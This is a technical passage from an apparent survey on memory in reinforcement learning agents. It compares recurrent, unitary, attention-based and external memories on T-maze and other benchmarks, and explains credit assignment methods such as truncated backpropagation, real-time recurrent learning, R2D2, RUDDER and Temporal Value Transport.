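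If the environment departs from this pattern with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the linear version is no longer exact. Zhao and colleagues therefore multiply the old content by $1-\delta$ and the new evidence by $\delta$. They prove that, with a suitable $\delta$, the state estimate is wrong at a long-run rate of order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same order as for exact Bayesian updating. In their simulation with two states, $\delta = 0$ failed because old evidence never faded, so the memory could not track an unexpected jump. With $\delta = 1$, the memory held only the latest observation, which was unreliable. A keep factor $1-\delta$ closer to 1 is therefore not always better, and the right value depends on how predictable the environment is.

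They also trained agents in a small game with 12 positions on a ring and four beacons, which the agents observed unreliably. One memory held the exact log-beliefs, computed from the true probabilities. Agents that received these numbers directly learned slowly and erratically, because the numbers kept drifting further below zero. Agents that received the same information as ordinary probabilities got the best returns of all. So a memory can contain everything the agent needs in a form that is hard for the policy head to use. An S5 layer trained from scratch needed 256 numbers to match a 12-number memory with a structure modelled on the theory, and both did worse than the memories built from the true probabilities.

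### Complex-valued and belief-structured memories

The keep factors above are less than 1, so content shrinks unless the network refreshes it. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues avoid this with recurrent states made of complex numbers, each of which one can picture as an arrow with a length and an angle. Their recurrence is

$$z_t = g\left(U z_{t-1} + V x_t\right),$$

where $U$ is a unitary matrix, the complex counterpart of a rotation. It changes the direction of the state but never its overall length, after 50 steps or after 5,000. (The function $g$ can shorten or lengthen each arrow but preserves its angle, so the complete update keeps lengths only approximately.) The LRU's state is also complex, but in its usual form every arrow shrinks.

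Bhethanabhotla and colleagues replaced a GRU with each of three versions of this memory and compared the results on seven tasks, most with five training runs. In RockSample, where a rover must judge many rocks from repeated unreliable measurements, the best version earned about twice the GRU's return of roughly 12 on the smaller of two grids. The new memories did no better than the GRU on the T-maze of length 75, and all methods performed about equally on one of the two walking tasks. The largest gains came on Craftax, a survival game, but the size of that advantage is doubtful because they could not reproduce the published GRU results there. The version whose rotation depends on the input was best on the other walking task but made no progress on Craftax.

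These results fit a memory that is good at accumulating evidence. But a rotation can't erase anything, so to remove an outdated fact, the network has to write something that cancels it, unless $g$ happens to shrink it.

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) stores an estimate in one part of the memory state and the uncertainty of that estimate in another, and gives both to the policy head. RWKV is a recurrent architecture designed to train as efficiently as a Transformer, though the experiment used a simplified stand-in for it. In the test task, an agent receives noisy readings of a hidden label, +1 or −1, and can either guess the label or wait, with a penalty of 0.05 for waiting. The amount of noise varies between episodes, and the agent isn't told what it is.

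Across three training runs, the split state averaged a return of 0.919 and an ordinary recurrent summary 0.924. With more noise than in training, the split state averaged 0.650 and the recurrent summary 0.643. Both differences are within the error bars. The task also hardly needs memory, since an agent with no memory scored 0.909. Splitting the state is a reasonable idea, because a stored average doesn't show how much evidence produced it, but this experiment can't show whether the split helps.

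### Reading stored entries by attention

For each step $i$, a network with attention computes two vectors from that step's features and stores them: a key $k_i$, which other steps can match against, and a value $v_i$, the content to read out. At step $t$ it computes a query $q_t$ and compares the query with every key. The comparison gives each entry a score, and the scores determine the weights of the mixture:

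$$\text{score}_i = \frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\text{score}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\text{score}_j}}, \qquad \text{result} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

At the T-junction the agent has 50 earlier entries: one for the sign and 49 for the corridor. Suppose the query matches the sign's key with a score of 4 and every other key with a score of 0. The sign's entry then gets

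$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 49} \approx 53\%$$

of the weight. The corridor entries share the remaining 47%. If the sign's value is +1 for "Up" and the corridor values are 0, the result is 0.53. With a score of 8, the sign's share rises to 98%.

The number of competing entries affects the sign's weight in this calculation, but how long ago the agent saw the sign does not. With 999 corridor entries, a score of 8 gives the sign only 75% of the weight, and a score of 4 gives it 5%. The score has to rise to 10.8 to keep the weight at 98%. Attention therefore doesn't lose old entries the way a leaky cell does, but a longer history can leave them with little weight.

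Outdated entries cause a different problem. If the agent has seen an "Up" sign and later a "Down" sign, and both score 8, their values cancel and the result is 0. Attention alone takes no account of order, so it doesn't favour the later sign. Transformers therefore add information about position, and the network must learn during training to use it to give newer signs higher scores. If the newer sign scores 8 and the older one 4, the newer gets 97% of the weight.

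Transformers were slow to catch on in reinforcement learning. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard Transformer often did no better than an agent that acted at random. Their Gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL) makes two changes. It moves a normalisation step so that information has an unobstructed path from the first layer to the last. It also puts a gate similar to the GRU's around each part of a layer, biased so that at the start of training the layer passes on its input nearly unchanged and the agent acts almost entirely on its current observation. Parisotto and colleagues hypothesise that this helps because an agent usually has to learn simple reactions, such as those needed for walking, before it can benefit from memory, such as remembering a route.

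GTrXL's gates operate between layers, not between time steps, so they don't erase old entries. The agent caches the last 512 steps at each of 12 layers, and each layer reads the cache of the one below, so the agent can receive information from up to 6,144 steps back. After 10 billion steps of training on DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional games, it scored much higher than an LSTM on the games that need memory and slightly higher on the others.

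### External memories

Before Transformers took over, several groups gave recurrent networks a separate memory with numbered slots. The best known is the Differentiable Neural Computer, which DeepMind researchers published in 2016. At each step a controller network outputs a weight $w_i$ for each slot, an erase vector $r$ and a new content vector $v$, and the memory changes to

$$M_i \leftarrow M_i \odot (1 - w_i r) + w_i v.$$

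The network learns where to write in memory, what to erase and what to add. If a slot holds +1 for "Up", writing −1 with full erasure leaves −1, while writing −1 without erasure leaves 0. The controller finds slots by their content, by whether they are free and by the order in which they were written. The design is powerful but complicated. MERLIN, an agent also trained on prediction, used it as its memory. GTrXL exceeded MERLIN's scores with a simpler design, but the comparison is only approximate because their training differed.

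Neural Map, which Emilio Parisotto and Ruslan Salakhutdinov proposed in 2017, has a fixed rule for where to write. Its memory is a two-dimensional grid that corresponds to places in the environment, and the agent can write only to the square for its current position. The agent learns what to write there. The rule suits mazes because the agent automatically updates the right square when it returns to a place. But the rule requires the agent's position, and the agent can't correct its record of a place without going back.

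More recent work studies when a network should write. Chen's AURA stores key-value pairs by adding them into a single small matrix, and a gate allows a write only when the current observation would change the next action. On a synthetic recall task, Chen reports that AURA succeeded every time with far fewer writes than a memory that writes at every step. With equally few writes at random or regular times, the success rate was only about 37%. Taken literally, the rule would skip the T-maze sign, since the agent moves right next whatever the sign shows. The gate presumably still works for recall because training sends later action errors back through it. With a real robot policy in simulation, AURA made a seventh as many writes as an always-writing cache, but the success rate was 23% with or without the memory.

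### What the designs cost

The following table compares the main designs.

| Design | Size and cost per step | How old content fades | How new content replaces old |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM or GRU | Fixed | At a rate the gates set | A gate erases it in one step |
| Fixed linear recurrence | Fixed, and training runs in parallel | At a constant rate | By outweighing it |
| Unitary recurrence | Fixed | Hardly at all | By cancelling it |
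| Attention over the full history | Grows with every step | By dilution among more entries | By scoring higher |
| Attention over recent steps only | Fixed | All at once, when it leaves the window | Automatically, after a delay |
| External slots with erasure | Fixed | When the controller erases it | The controller overwrites the slot |

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, report memory sizes for agents with comparable networks. Their GRU's state takes up 3.1 kilobytes. Their Transformer adds about 6 kilobytes at every step, or 24.6 megabytes after 4,000 steps. At that rate, a robot using the Transformer and acting ten times a second would accumulate about 5 gigabytes in a day.

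One design combines a buffer of recent steps with a running summary of older ones. The agent uses attention to read the buffer, which holds at most 32 steps. When the buffer is full, the network computes a new summary of four vectors from the old summary and the buffer, replaces the old summary and empties the buffer. Memory use totals 250 kilobytes, however long the task lasts. On one task, which involves finding a key and a door, a summary of one vector did about as well as one of sixteen, so the summary's capacity did not limit performance there.

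### Replacing what is out of date

Most memory tasks, including the T-maze, test only retention, because the agent stores a fact once and it stays true until the end. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, built tasks in which stored facts go out of date. Their Endless T-Maze is a chain of corridors, each beginning with a new sign for the next junction, so the previous sign is no longer useful. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. In one version all corridors have the same length, and in the other the length varies at random up to a maximum.

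The researchers compared five agents, each trained ten times:

- an LSTM;
- GTrXL;
- Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM), which holds traces that decay exponentially;
- Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM), a matrix whose entries the network strengthens or weakens at each step by learned factors;
- an agent without memory.

The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent took every turn correctly, for corridors of up to ten cells.

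| Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fixed length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 3, fixed length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 10, fixed length | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1, random length | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 3, random length | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 10, random length | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

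FFM matches or nearly matches the LSTM when the signs arrive on a regular schedule, and fails completely when they don't. A memory with fixed decay rates could be expected to behave this way, because no single $\lambda$ suits both short and long gaps. The LSTM doesn't depend on the schedule, because a new sign can trigger the erasure. In a follow-up comparison, a recurrent network without gates succeeded in only a few settings, a GRU succeeded in more, and the LSTM coped best with corridor lengths it had not trained on.

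Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest from this ranking that learned, adaptive forgetting is the key to rewriting. This explanation fits the three recurrent networks well but SHM less well, since SHM's factors also adapt to the input. GTrXL's scores are weak evidence about rewriting, because it already fails with one corridor, where there is nothing to rewrite. Its 0.17 on three corridors is close to the 0.125 expected from guessing. Attention can hold one sign, since the full-history Transformer of Wang, Xue and colleagues solved a T-maze with 128 cells every time. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute GTrXL's failure to unstable training when rewards are rare.

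In their second task, Color-Cubes, the agent has to find a cube of a given colour on a grid while the other cubes occasionally jump to new places. With several cubes, the agent can't just replace one fact with another. It must update some entries in memory and keep the rest, including those for cubes that are irrelevant now but may be the next target. All five agents scored zero on this version. On the version with a single cube, where nothing needs rewriting, GTrXL, FFM and SHM had perfect scores and the LSTM succeeded about half the time.

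Wang, Xue and colleagues tested rewriting over longer periods. They trained agents on tasks of 500 steps, froze the weights, and ran them for 4,000 steps without resetting the memory. In Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly looks for a hidden key and door in a dark room. In MazeRunner, it reaches a series of goals in a maze and has to work out the controls. The layout either stayed the same or changed during the run. The scores are the number of doors or goals per 500 steps, measured late in the run or after a layout change.

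| Memory | Same room | New rooms | Same maze | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, overwritten | 46.0 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| Summary, added to | 45.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Buffer of 32 steps, no summary | 2.9 | 1.9 | 19.2 | 17.9 |
| GRU | 40.6 | 1.6 | 19.1 | 16.1 |
| Full-history Transformer | 28.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

At the original 500 steps, the overwritten summary, the GRU and the Transformer had performed almost equally on Key-to-Door, with 27 to 30 doors. The agents in the first two rows give the most informative comparison, because they differ only in whether the network replaces the old summary or adds to it. Adding makes no difference while the room stays the same, but it ruins performance in the mazes. The added summaries grew to tens of times the size of the overwritten ones and drifted steadily in one direction. Wiping this memory before each new attempt at the maze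 eliminated the decline, so the accumulated content was the cause.

The Transformer's collapse is harder to interpret. It still has every record, but its histories are up to eight times longer than any it trained on. Old content alone doesn't explain the decline, because wiping the memory before each attempt did not stop it. The MazeRunner scores also need careful interpretation. An agent with only a 32-step buffer did as well as the GRU, so much of that task apparently requires no long-term memory. Even the best agent recovered in only about a third of the new Key-to-Door rooms.

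### Which memory does best?

Benchmark results depend heavily on the tasks. *POPGym* (2023) offered the first large comparison, with 15 environments and 13 kinds of memory, and Wang and colleagues cite the GRU as its strongest performer. *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) compared a GRU with Transformer-XL, the ungated predecessor of GTrXL. Transformer-XL did better on tasks of limited length, but only with an additional training loss for reconstructing observations. *Memory Gym* then made the tasks endless, and the GRU won by a wide margin on all three. In one of them, the agent sees a new command each round and has to carry out the whole list so far, so the list grows until the agent makes a mistake.

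The ranking of architectures can change even within one study. In Wang and colleagues' study of untrained recurrent networks, the trained LRU had a higher average return than the trained GRU on POPGym tasks (0.458 against about 0.435). The GRU scored higher on simulated robot bodies (843 against 832) and on games with image observations (0.676 against 0.624). On those games, an LRU with random recurrent weights scored higher than both, at 0.694.

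A memory can also affect the return for reasons that have nothing to do with remembering. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, separate these effects with pairs of games that differ only in whether the agent can observe everything. They take two measurements:

- The observability gap is how much return the agent loses when the game hides information.
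- The memory bias is how much the return changes when the researchers add a memory to an agent that can already observe everything and so doesn't need one.

Two of the seven memories tested had nearly the same return on the games with hidden information, 0.469 and 0.471. The first had an observability gap that was 0.090 smaller, but its memory bias was 0.091 worse. It was better at recovering what the games hid, but it made the rest of the learning harder, which cancelled this advantage. All seven memories had a negative bias. Larger recurrent states tended to reduce the gap, while stacking more memory layers tended to worsen the bias. The LRU had the best overall return, though other settings could change the order.

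They also measured how strongly each past observation influenced the agent's current value estimates. In the fully observable games, only the latest observation should matter, but observations from the first two thirds of an episode had a substantial influence in every game. This influence makes the agents fragile. When the researchers added noise to a single past frame, the LRU agent's action values and preferred actions changed, and the effect could last long after that frame. Shuffling the first few observations of an episode had similar effects, including on a Transformer.

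## How reward trains the latent state and the memory

Training determines what a network stores, within the limits set by the design of its memory. In the simplest agents, the only training signal is reward, one number per step with no information about what to encode or remember. Training turns this number into a change to every weight in two stages. First, a learning rule determines whether each action probability or predicted value should go up or down. Then the chain rule of calculus determines how much each weight contributed to that probability or value.

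### From reward to outputs

Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. Let $\theta$ stand for all the network's weights and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return from the start of an episode. The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ is a product,

$$P_\theta(\tau) = p_{\text{env}}(\tau) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $p_{\text{env}}$ collects the environment's own probabilities for states and observations. Since $\nabla P = P\, \nabla \log P$, the gradient of the expected return is

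$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau G_0(\tau)\, \nabla P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_0 \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and $p_{\text{env}}$ drops out because it doesn't depend on the weights. The agent can therefore estimate this gradient from episodes it has played, without knowing $T$ or $O$. An action also can't influence rewards that came before it. Those rewards add only noise, and removing them leaves

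$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t G_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right].$$

Many implementations, including the one in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), leave out the factor $\gamma^t$. Without it, the agent learns which way to turn at the T-junction from the return counted from the junction, which is 4 or −0.1 however long the corridor was.

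Estimates from single episodes are noisy, so most agents subtract a predicted value and use $G_t - \hat V(h_t)$ in place of $G_t$. An action then becomes more likely only if it turned out better than expected. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, because for any history

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Temporal-difference (TD) methods train predicted values and don't wait for the episode to end. The network's predictions usually violate the equation for optimal action values given earlier, and the size of the violation is the TD error. In the version that Lambrechts and colleagues use,

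$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(h_{t+1}, a') - Q_\theta(h_t, a_t), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \delta_t\, \nabla Q_\theta(h_t, a_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. To derive the update, call the first two terms of the error the target $y$, treat $y$ as a constant and take a gradient step on $\tfrac12 (y - Q_\theta)^2$. The target contains only one step of the episode's randomness, so it is less noisy than a full return, but it inherits any error in the network's own predictions. Many agents combine the two methods. A value head learns from TD errors, and the policy head uses those errors instead of $G_t - \hat V$.

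### Back through the latent state

Suppose the policy head computes a score $w_b \cdot z$ for each action $b$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that attention uses. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid h)}{\partial z} = w_a - \sum_b \pi(b \mid h)\, w_b.$$

This is the weight vector of the chosen action minus the average weight vector of all actions. Multiplying it by how much better than expected the action turned out gives the direction in which training pushes the latent state. The chain rule then multiplies this push by $\partial z / \partial \phi$ to get the change for each encoder weight $\phi$.

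If a feature adds the same amount to every action's score, its entry in this vector is zero, so the policy head's gradient does not train the encoder to compute it. The value head adds a gradient along the features that it reads. Training by reward therefore strengthens features that change action probabilities or predicted values, and a feature may change only one of these. In the T-maze corridor, for example, the best move is always to the right, so the policy head can choose it without the agent's position, but the value head can't predict values accurately without the position because discounting makes them depend on it.

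Random initial weights let irrelevant details into the latent state, and the gradient doesn't actively delete them, so they can stay until other changes displace them. But Lambrechts and colleagues found that, as training went on, their agents' recurrent states held less and less information about variables irrelevant to acting.

For a recurrent memory, the chain rule has to continue across time steps. The latent state at the junction depends on the one before it, and so on back to the sign. If $L_T$ is the loss at step $T$, its gradient with respect to an earlier latent state is

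$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial L_T}{\partial z_T} \cdot \frac{\partial z_T}{\partial z_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k}.$$

This procedure is backpropagation through time. In the T-maze, the gradient is multiplied by 50 factors on its way back from the junction to the sign. If each factor scales the gradient by 0.9, only 0.5% of it reaches the first cell, and if each scales it by 1.1, it arrives at 117 times its original size. In an LSTM, the factor along the cell is mainly the keep gate, so a gate of 0.99 preserves 61% of both the stored number and the gradient over the 50 steps. With attention, the path from the junction to the sign's stored entry has a single step, and the gradient on the entry's value is proportional to its attention weight. Before training, when all 50 entries score about the same, that weight is around 2%.

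### Learning to write and to read

Backpropagation can improve what the network writes only if something already reads it. The following example is an illustration, simplified to two weights. The sign is $s = +1$ for "Up" and $s = -1$ for "Down". A write weight $u$ stores $us$ in memory, which keeps it perfectly. At the junction, a read weight $w$ turns it into the score $uws$, and the agent turns up with probability $\sigma(uws)$. Whichever sign it saw, the probability of the correct turn is $\sigma(uw)$. If a correct turn pays 4 and a wrong one 0,

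$$J = 4\sigma(uw), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = 4\sigma(uw)\left(1-\sigma(uw)\right) w, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = 4\sigma(uw)\left(1-\sigma(uw)\right) u.$$

The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight. Both gradients are about 0.01 when both weights are 0.01, and about 0.79 when both weights are 1. If both weights are exactly 0, neither ever changes.

Learning therefore starts with a long plateau. With a learning rate of 0.01, it takes about 230 updates to raise both weights from 0.01 to 0.1, and the agent still takes the correct turn only 50.25% of the time. Another 240 updates raise the weights to 1 and the success rate to 73%. Someone who watched only the return for the first 230 updates could mistakenly conclude that the agent wasn't learning to remember.

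The plateau disappears if the memory stores the sign from the start. With $u = 1$ and $w = 0$, the gradient on $w$ is 1. This helps explain why the agents with untrained recurrent weights did so well in the earlier experiments. Random recurrent weights usually store some trace of every observation, so the agent only has to learn to read it.

In the same example, subtracting a predicted value from the return removes nearly all the noise in the gradient estimate. With both weights at 0.01, a single episode gives an estimated gradient for $u$ of 0.02 after a correct turn and 0 after a wrong one. If the agent first subtracts the expected return of 2, the estimate is about 0.01 after either turn.

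### Cutting the gradient short

Backpropagation through time stores the activations of every step and then works through them in reverse order, which takes a lot of memory and computation in long episodes. Most recurrent agents therefore use truncated backpropagation, which cuts each episode into segments and stops the gradient at the start of each one. With segments of 20 steps, the gradient from the T-junction never reaches the first cell. It still trains the read weight $w$ but not the write weight $u$, so the agent can learn to use a sign that its memory happens to hold, but not to store one.

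Farr, Reddi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, studied the extreme case, an agent that learns from each step as it happens and then discards it. Truncated backpropagation then covers one step only. Their alternative carries the derivative forward. At every step, the agent updates a matrix $S_t$ that records how its recurrent weights $\psi$ have affected its present state:

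$$S_t = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \psi} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial \psi} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial z_{t-1}}\, S_{t-1}.$$

When a reward arrives, $S_t$ already contains the influence of all earlier steps, so no backward pass through those steps is needed. Updating $S_t$ in an ordinary recurrent network with $n$ units takes on the order of $n^4$ operations per step, or about 270 million for 128 units. Farr and colleagues connect each recurrent unit only to itself, which makes the number of operations proportional to the number of weights.

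In a chain task that tested the method, the agent saw one bit and had to repeat it after a delay. With one-step gradients, a GRU and the self-connected network both scored near zero at delays beyond 16 steps, as did a network without memory. With exact gradients, the self-connected network stayed near the maximum up to 48 steps and then declined. Its architecture was the same in both cases, so the gradient made the difference. The encoder still receives a one-step gradient, because tracking its influence on all later states would take too much computation.

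The forward method also produces stale gradients, because $S_t$ accumulates derivatives over many steps and the weights change at every step. Farr and colleagues found that the resulting error grew as the task required longer memory, from almost nothing at 4 steps to its peak at 16, the longest they tried. However, *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports better results with stale gradients than with recomputed ones on a simulated four-legged robot, possibly because the stale gradients kept the policy from changing too fast.

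### Replaying memories made by older weights

Replay buffers create a similar difficulty. A batch drawn from the buffer may start in the middle of an episode, and the network needs an initial recurrent state. Zeros are the simplest choice, but they discard the information the agent had stored from earlier in the episode. The program can instead save the agent's recurrent state from that point and reuse it. However, older weights produced that state, and the current network might encode the same history quite differently.

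*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) examined this staleness and introduced R2D2, an agent built around remedies for it. R2D2 replays sequences of steps. It can start from the stored state and run the current network over a stretch of observations, called the burn-in, without training on them, to let the state adjust. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games.

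Burn-in alone would not solve the T-maze agent's problem. A 40-step burn-in that ends at the junction begins after the sign, so a network that starts from zeros cannot recover the sign. The stored state may contain the sign, but in an encoding from an older version of the network.

Later work has tried several ways round this:

- Wang, Xue and colleagues replay complete tasks and rebuild the whole memory with the current weights. Nothing is stale, but every update has to process the task from its beginning.
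- *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the stored states as trainable and corrects them by gradient descent along with the weights.
- Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, feed the recurrent layer with features from a fixed, pretrained image network. These features never change, so the program computes them once and stores them.

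The third method, RISE, mainly saves computation. With its original settings, R2D2 runs its image encoder 15,360 times per batch, while RISE runs its encoder 512 times, although R2D2 also updates twenty times as many values per batch. On five Atari games, RISE scored 22.9% higher than a standard recurrent version of the same agent and took 84% less time. The comparison somewhat favors RISE, because it could look back 160 steps and the standard version only 20. When Clark and colleagues deliberately fed the recurrent layer stale features from the agent's own encoder, performance dropped only slightly. Atari games require little memory, so stale features could reduce performance more on tasks that require more of it.

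### Remembering for long and assigning credit over long delays

An agent that can recall a distant observation may still be unable to learn which distant action paid off. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* gives each ability its own measure. The memory length is the number of recent observations that the agent needs in order to do as well as with its full history. The credit-assignment length is the number of steps before the best action has earned more than every alternative. Formally, it is the smallest $n$ for which

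$$G_n^\pi(h, a^*) > G_n^\pi(h, a') \quad \text{for every action } a' \text{ that is not among the best},$$

where $G_n^\pi$ is the expected sum of the next $n$ rewards. The length for a whole task is the longest such delay that the best policy encounters.

The passive and active T-mazes, introduced earlier, separate memory length from credit-assignment length. In this version, the agent receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule on its way to the junction. Every wrong step in the passive maze's corridor is penalized immediately, so the credit-assignment length is 1, while the memory length is the whole episode. In the active maze, the sign is one step to the left of the start. The first move to the left brings no advantage until the final turn, so both lengths equal the length of the episode.

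In the passive maze, agents with a Transformer succeeded at every memory length from 50 to 1,500 steps. LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where they did worse than the best policy without memory. Moving the sign by one cell made both kinds of agent fail. In the active maze, neither kind solved the task at a length of 250, although Transformer agents did better than LSTM agents at lengths around 100. Adding layers helped only at lengths up to about 100.

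Memory capacity can't explain the failure, because the same Transformer had remembered a sign for 1,500 steps. Nor can navigation, because the agents reached the junction. Scarce data may still have contributed. Every passive episode shows the sign, but an active episode shows it only if the agent steps left. The agent gets no extra reward for stepping left until it has learned to read the sign, but it sees few signs to learn from until it steps left often.

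The two mazes differ because credit reaches earlier steps by two routes. What the network wrote at step 0 affects the turn at step 1,500 through the network's own activations, so backpropagation can follow that route, and attention shortens it to one step. The decision to walk left affects the reward through the environment. The agent can't differentiate the environment, so it has to learn from statistics that episodes with a left step end better. Hung and colleagues likewise note that sending gradients only to earlier recurrent states doesn't train the earlier actions.

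Their own experiments show that an agent can remember information for much longer than the horizon over which it assigns credit. In Passive Visual Match, the agent sees a coloured square, collects apples in another room for 30 seconds and then has to pick the matching colour. An agent with a discount factor of 0.96, which gives a horizon of 25 steps, solved the task by remembering the colour for about 450 steps. The reward came soon after the choice, so the agent could learn to read its memory without long-range credit assignment. An added loss for reconstructing its observations helped it learn to write to memory, and it did worse without that loss.

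### Why delay slows learning down

TD learning passes value back one step at a time. Suppose an agent always turns correctly in a T-maze and learns a table of values that starts at zero, with a learning rate of 0.1. The first success raises the value of the turn to 0.4. The second raises the value of the last corridor cell to 0.04, and the third raises the cell before it to 0.004. The starting cell needs about 510 successes to reach half its correct value. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that learning from delayed rewards can be slower still. Under their assumptions, the number of updates that TD learning needs to correct its errors grows exponentially with the delay.

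Eligibility traces speed this up by keeping a fading record of earlier gradients and applying each new TD error to all of them. Each step multiplies the earlier gradients in the record by $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, a gradient shrinks to 0.2% of its original size after 50 steps.

Full returns avoid passing credit back one step at a time, but they include every reward received in between. In Active Visual Match, the agent must first search two rooms for the coloured square. It then collects a varying number of apples, and the total reward from them has a variance of 630, a standard deviation of about 25 points. The correct match at the end gives a reward of 10. Hung and colleagues show that once the variance of such unrelated rewards is large, the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient falls in inverse proportion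 to it. All their agents without a special mechanism failed to learn the search.

### Sending credit straight back

RUDDER moves reward to the actions that led to it. An LSTM reads the episode and predicts its total return at every step. The new reward for each step is the change in this prediction. Suppose an agent can pick up a key that later opens a door worth 10 points. The agent takes the key in half of all episodes and then opens the door 80% of the time. Without the key, it gets nothing. The prediction starts at 4, rises to 8 when the agent takes the key, and reaches 10 when the door opens. The agent therefore receives 4 points as soon as it takes the key. If it walks past the key, the prediction drops to 0 and it immediately loses 4 points.

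A correction at the end of each episode makes up for any prediction error, so the new rewards add up to the old total and the best policies stay the same. If the predictions are perfect, the expected future reward after every step is zero, and the agent only has to average immediate rewards. The LSTM must still learn the long-range connection between the key and the door, but it can do so by ordinary supervised learning on finished episodes.

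On three small tasks built to have long delays, RUDDER learned much faster than its competitors, and its lead grew roughly exponentially with the delay. Its advantage was smaller across 52 Atari games, where it learned faster than its baseline on 32 and slower on 20, and had the higher final score on 29. It helped most on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues had selected for their delayed rewards. They warn that the LSTM takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can create spurious rewards.

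Temporal Value Transport (TVT), the method of Hung and colleagues, uses the agent's memory reads as pointers. When the agent stands before the door and reads strongly from the memory of taking the key, the algorithm concludes that the earlier moment mattered. It then adds a share of the present value to the reward at that moment:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat V_{t'+1}.$$

Here $t'$ is the time of reading, $w_{t'}[t]$ is the attention weight on the entry from step $t$, and $\alpha$ is a discount for the transfer (not the learning rate). With $\alpha = 0.9$, a weight of 0.8 and a predicted value of 10, taking the key earns 7.2 points. The algorithm skips entries within the ordinary discount horizon, because normal learning already covers them.

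TVT was the only method tested that learned to search for the square in Active Visual Match when the apple rewards were large. It also learned to take the key in a three-dimensional version of the key-and-door task. An LSTM without discounting also learned to take the key when the apple rewards barely varied, so noise was the main obstacle and a larger memory was not essential. TVT's weakness is that a strong read from memory can send value to an event that contributed nothing, because attention doesn't prove causation. On one ordinary task, TVT did slightly worse than the same agent without it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that TVT's added rewards, unlike their own redistribution, can change which policy is best.

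*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews the line of return-decomposition methods that began with RUDDER. Some fit per-step rewards so that their sum matches the episode's return. One spreads the return evenly over all steps, and another fits random subsets of steps to save computation. A different approach compares the actual outcome with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) applies this approach to memory, and credits each rewrite only for how much more useful it makes the memory than it was before.

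The problem remains unsolved. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten properties that an agent should have if it learns throughout its existence. One of them is persistent memory with long-range credit. They know of no published evaluation of an agent that has all ten.

### Too little signal, or the wrong one

Reward can train a representation only after the agent has found some reward. An agent that moves at random in the 50-cell T-maze takes 5,100 steps on average to first reach the junction, and until then no reward depends on the sign.

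Agents can be slow to learn to interpret images from reward alone, even when rewards are frequent. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object, with a reward that rose as the gripper got closer. Some agents learned from raw images, and others from compressed codes produced by a separate network trained beforehand on 10,000 images. When the object was always in the same place, the agents using codes succeeded almost every time after 10,000 episodes, compared with about 20% of the time for those using raw images. When the object was placed randomly, the agents using codes reached nearly 40%, while those using raw images learned nothing useful. The two groups also had different kinds of policy network, so the codes may not account for the whole gap.

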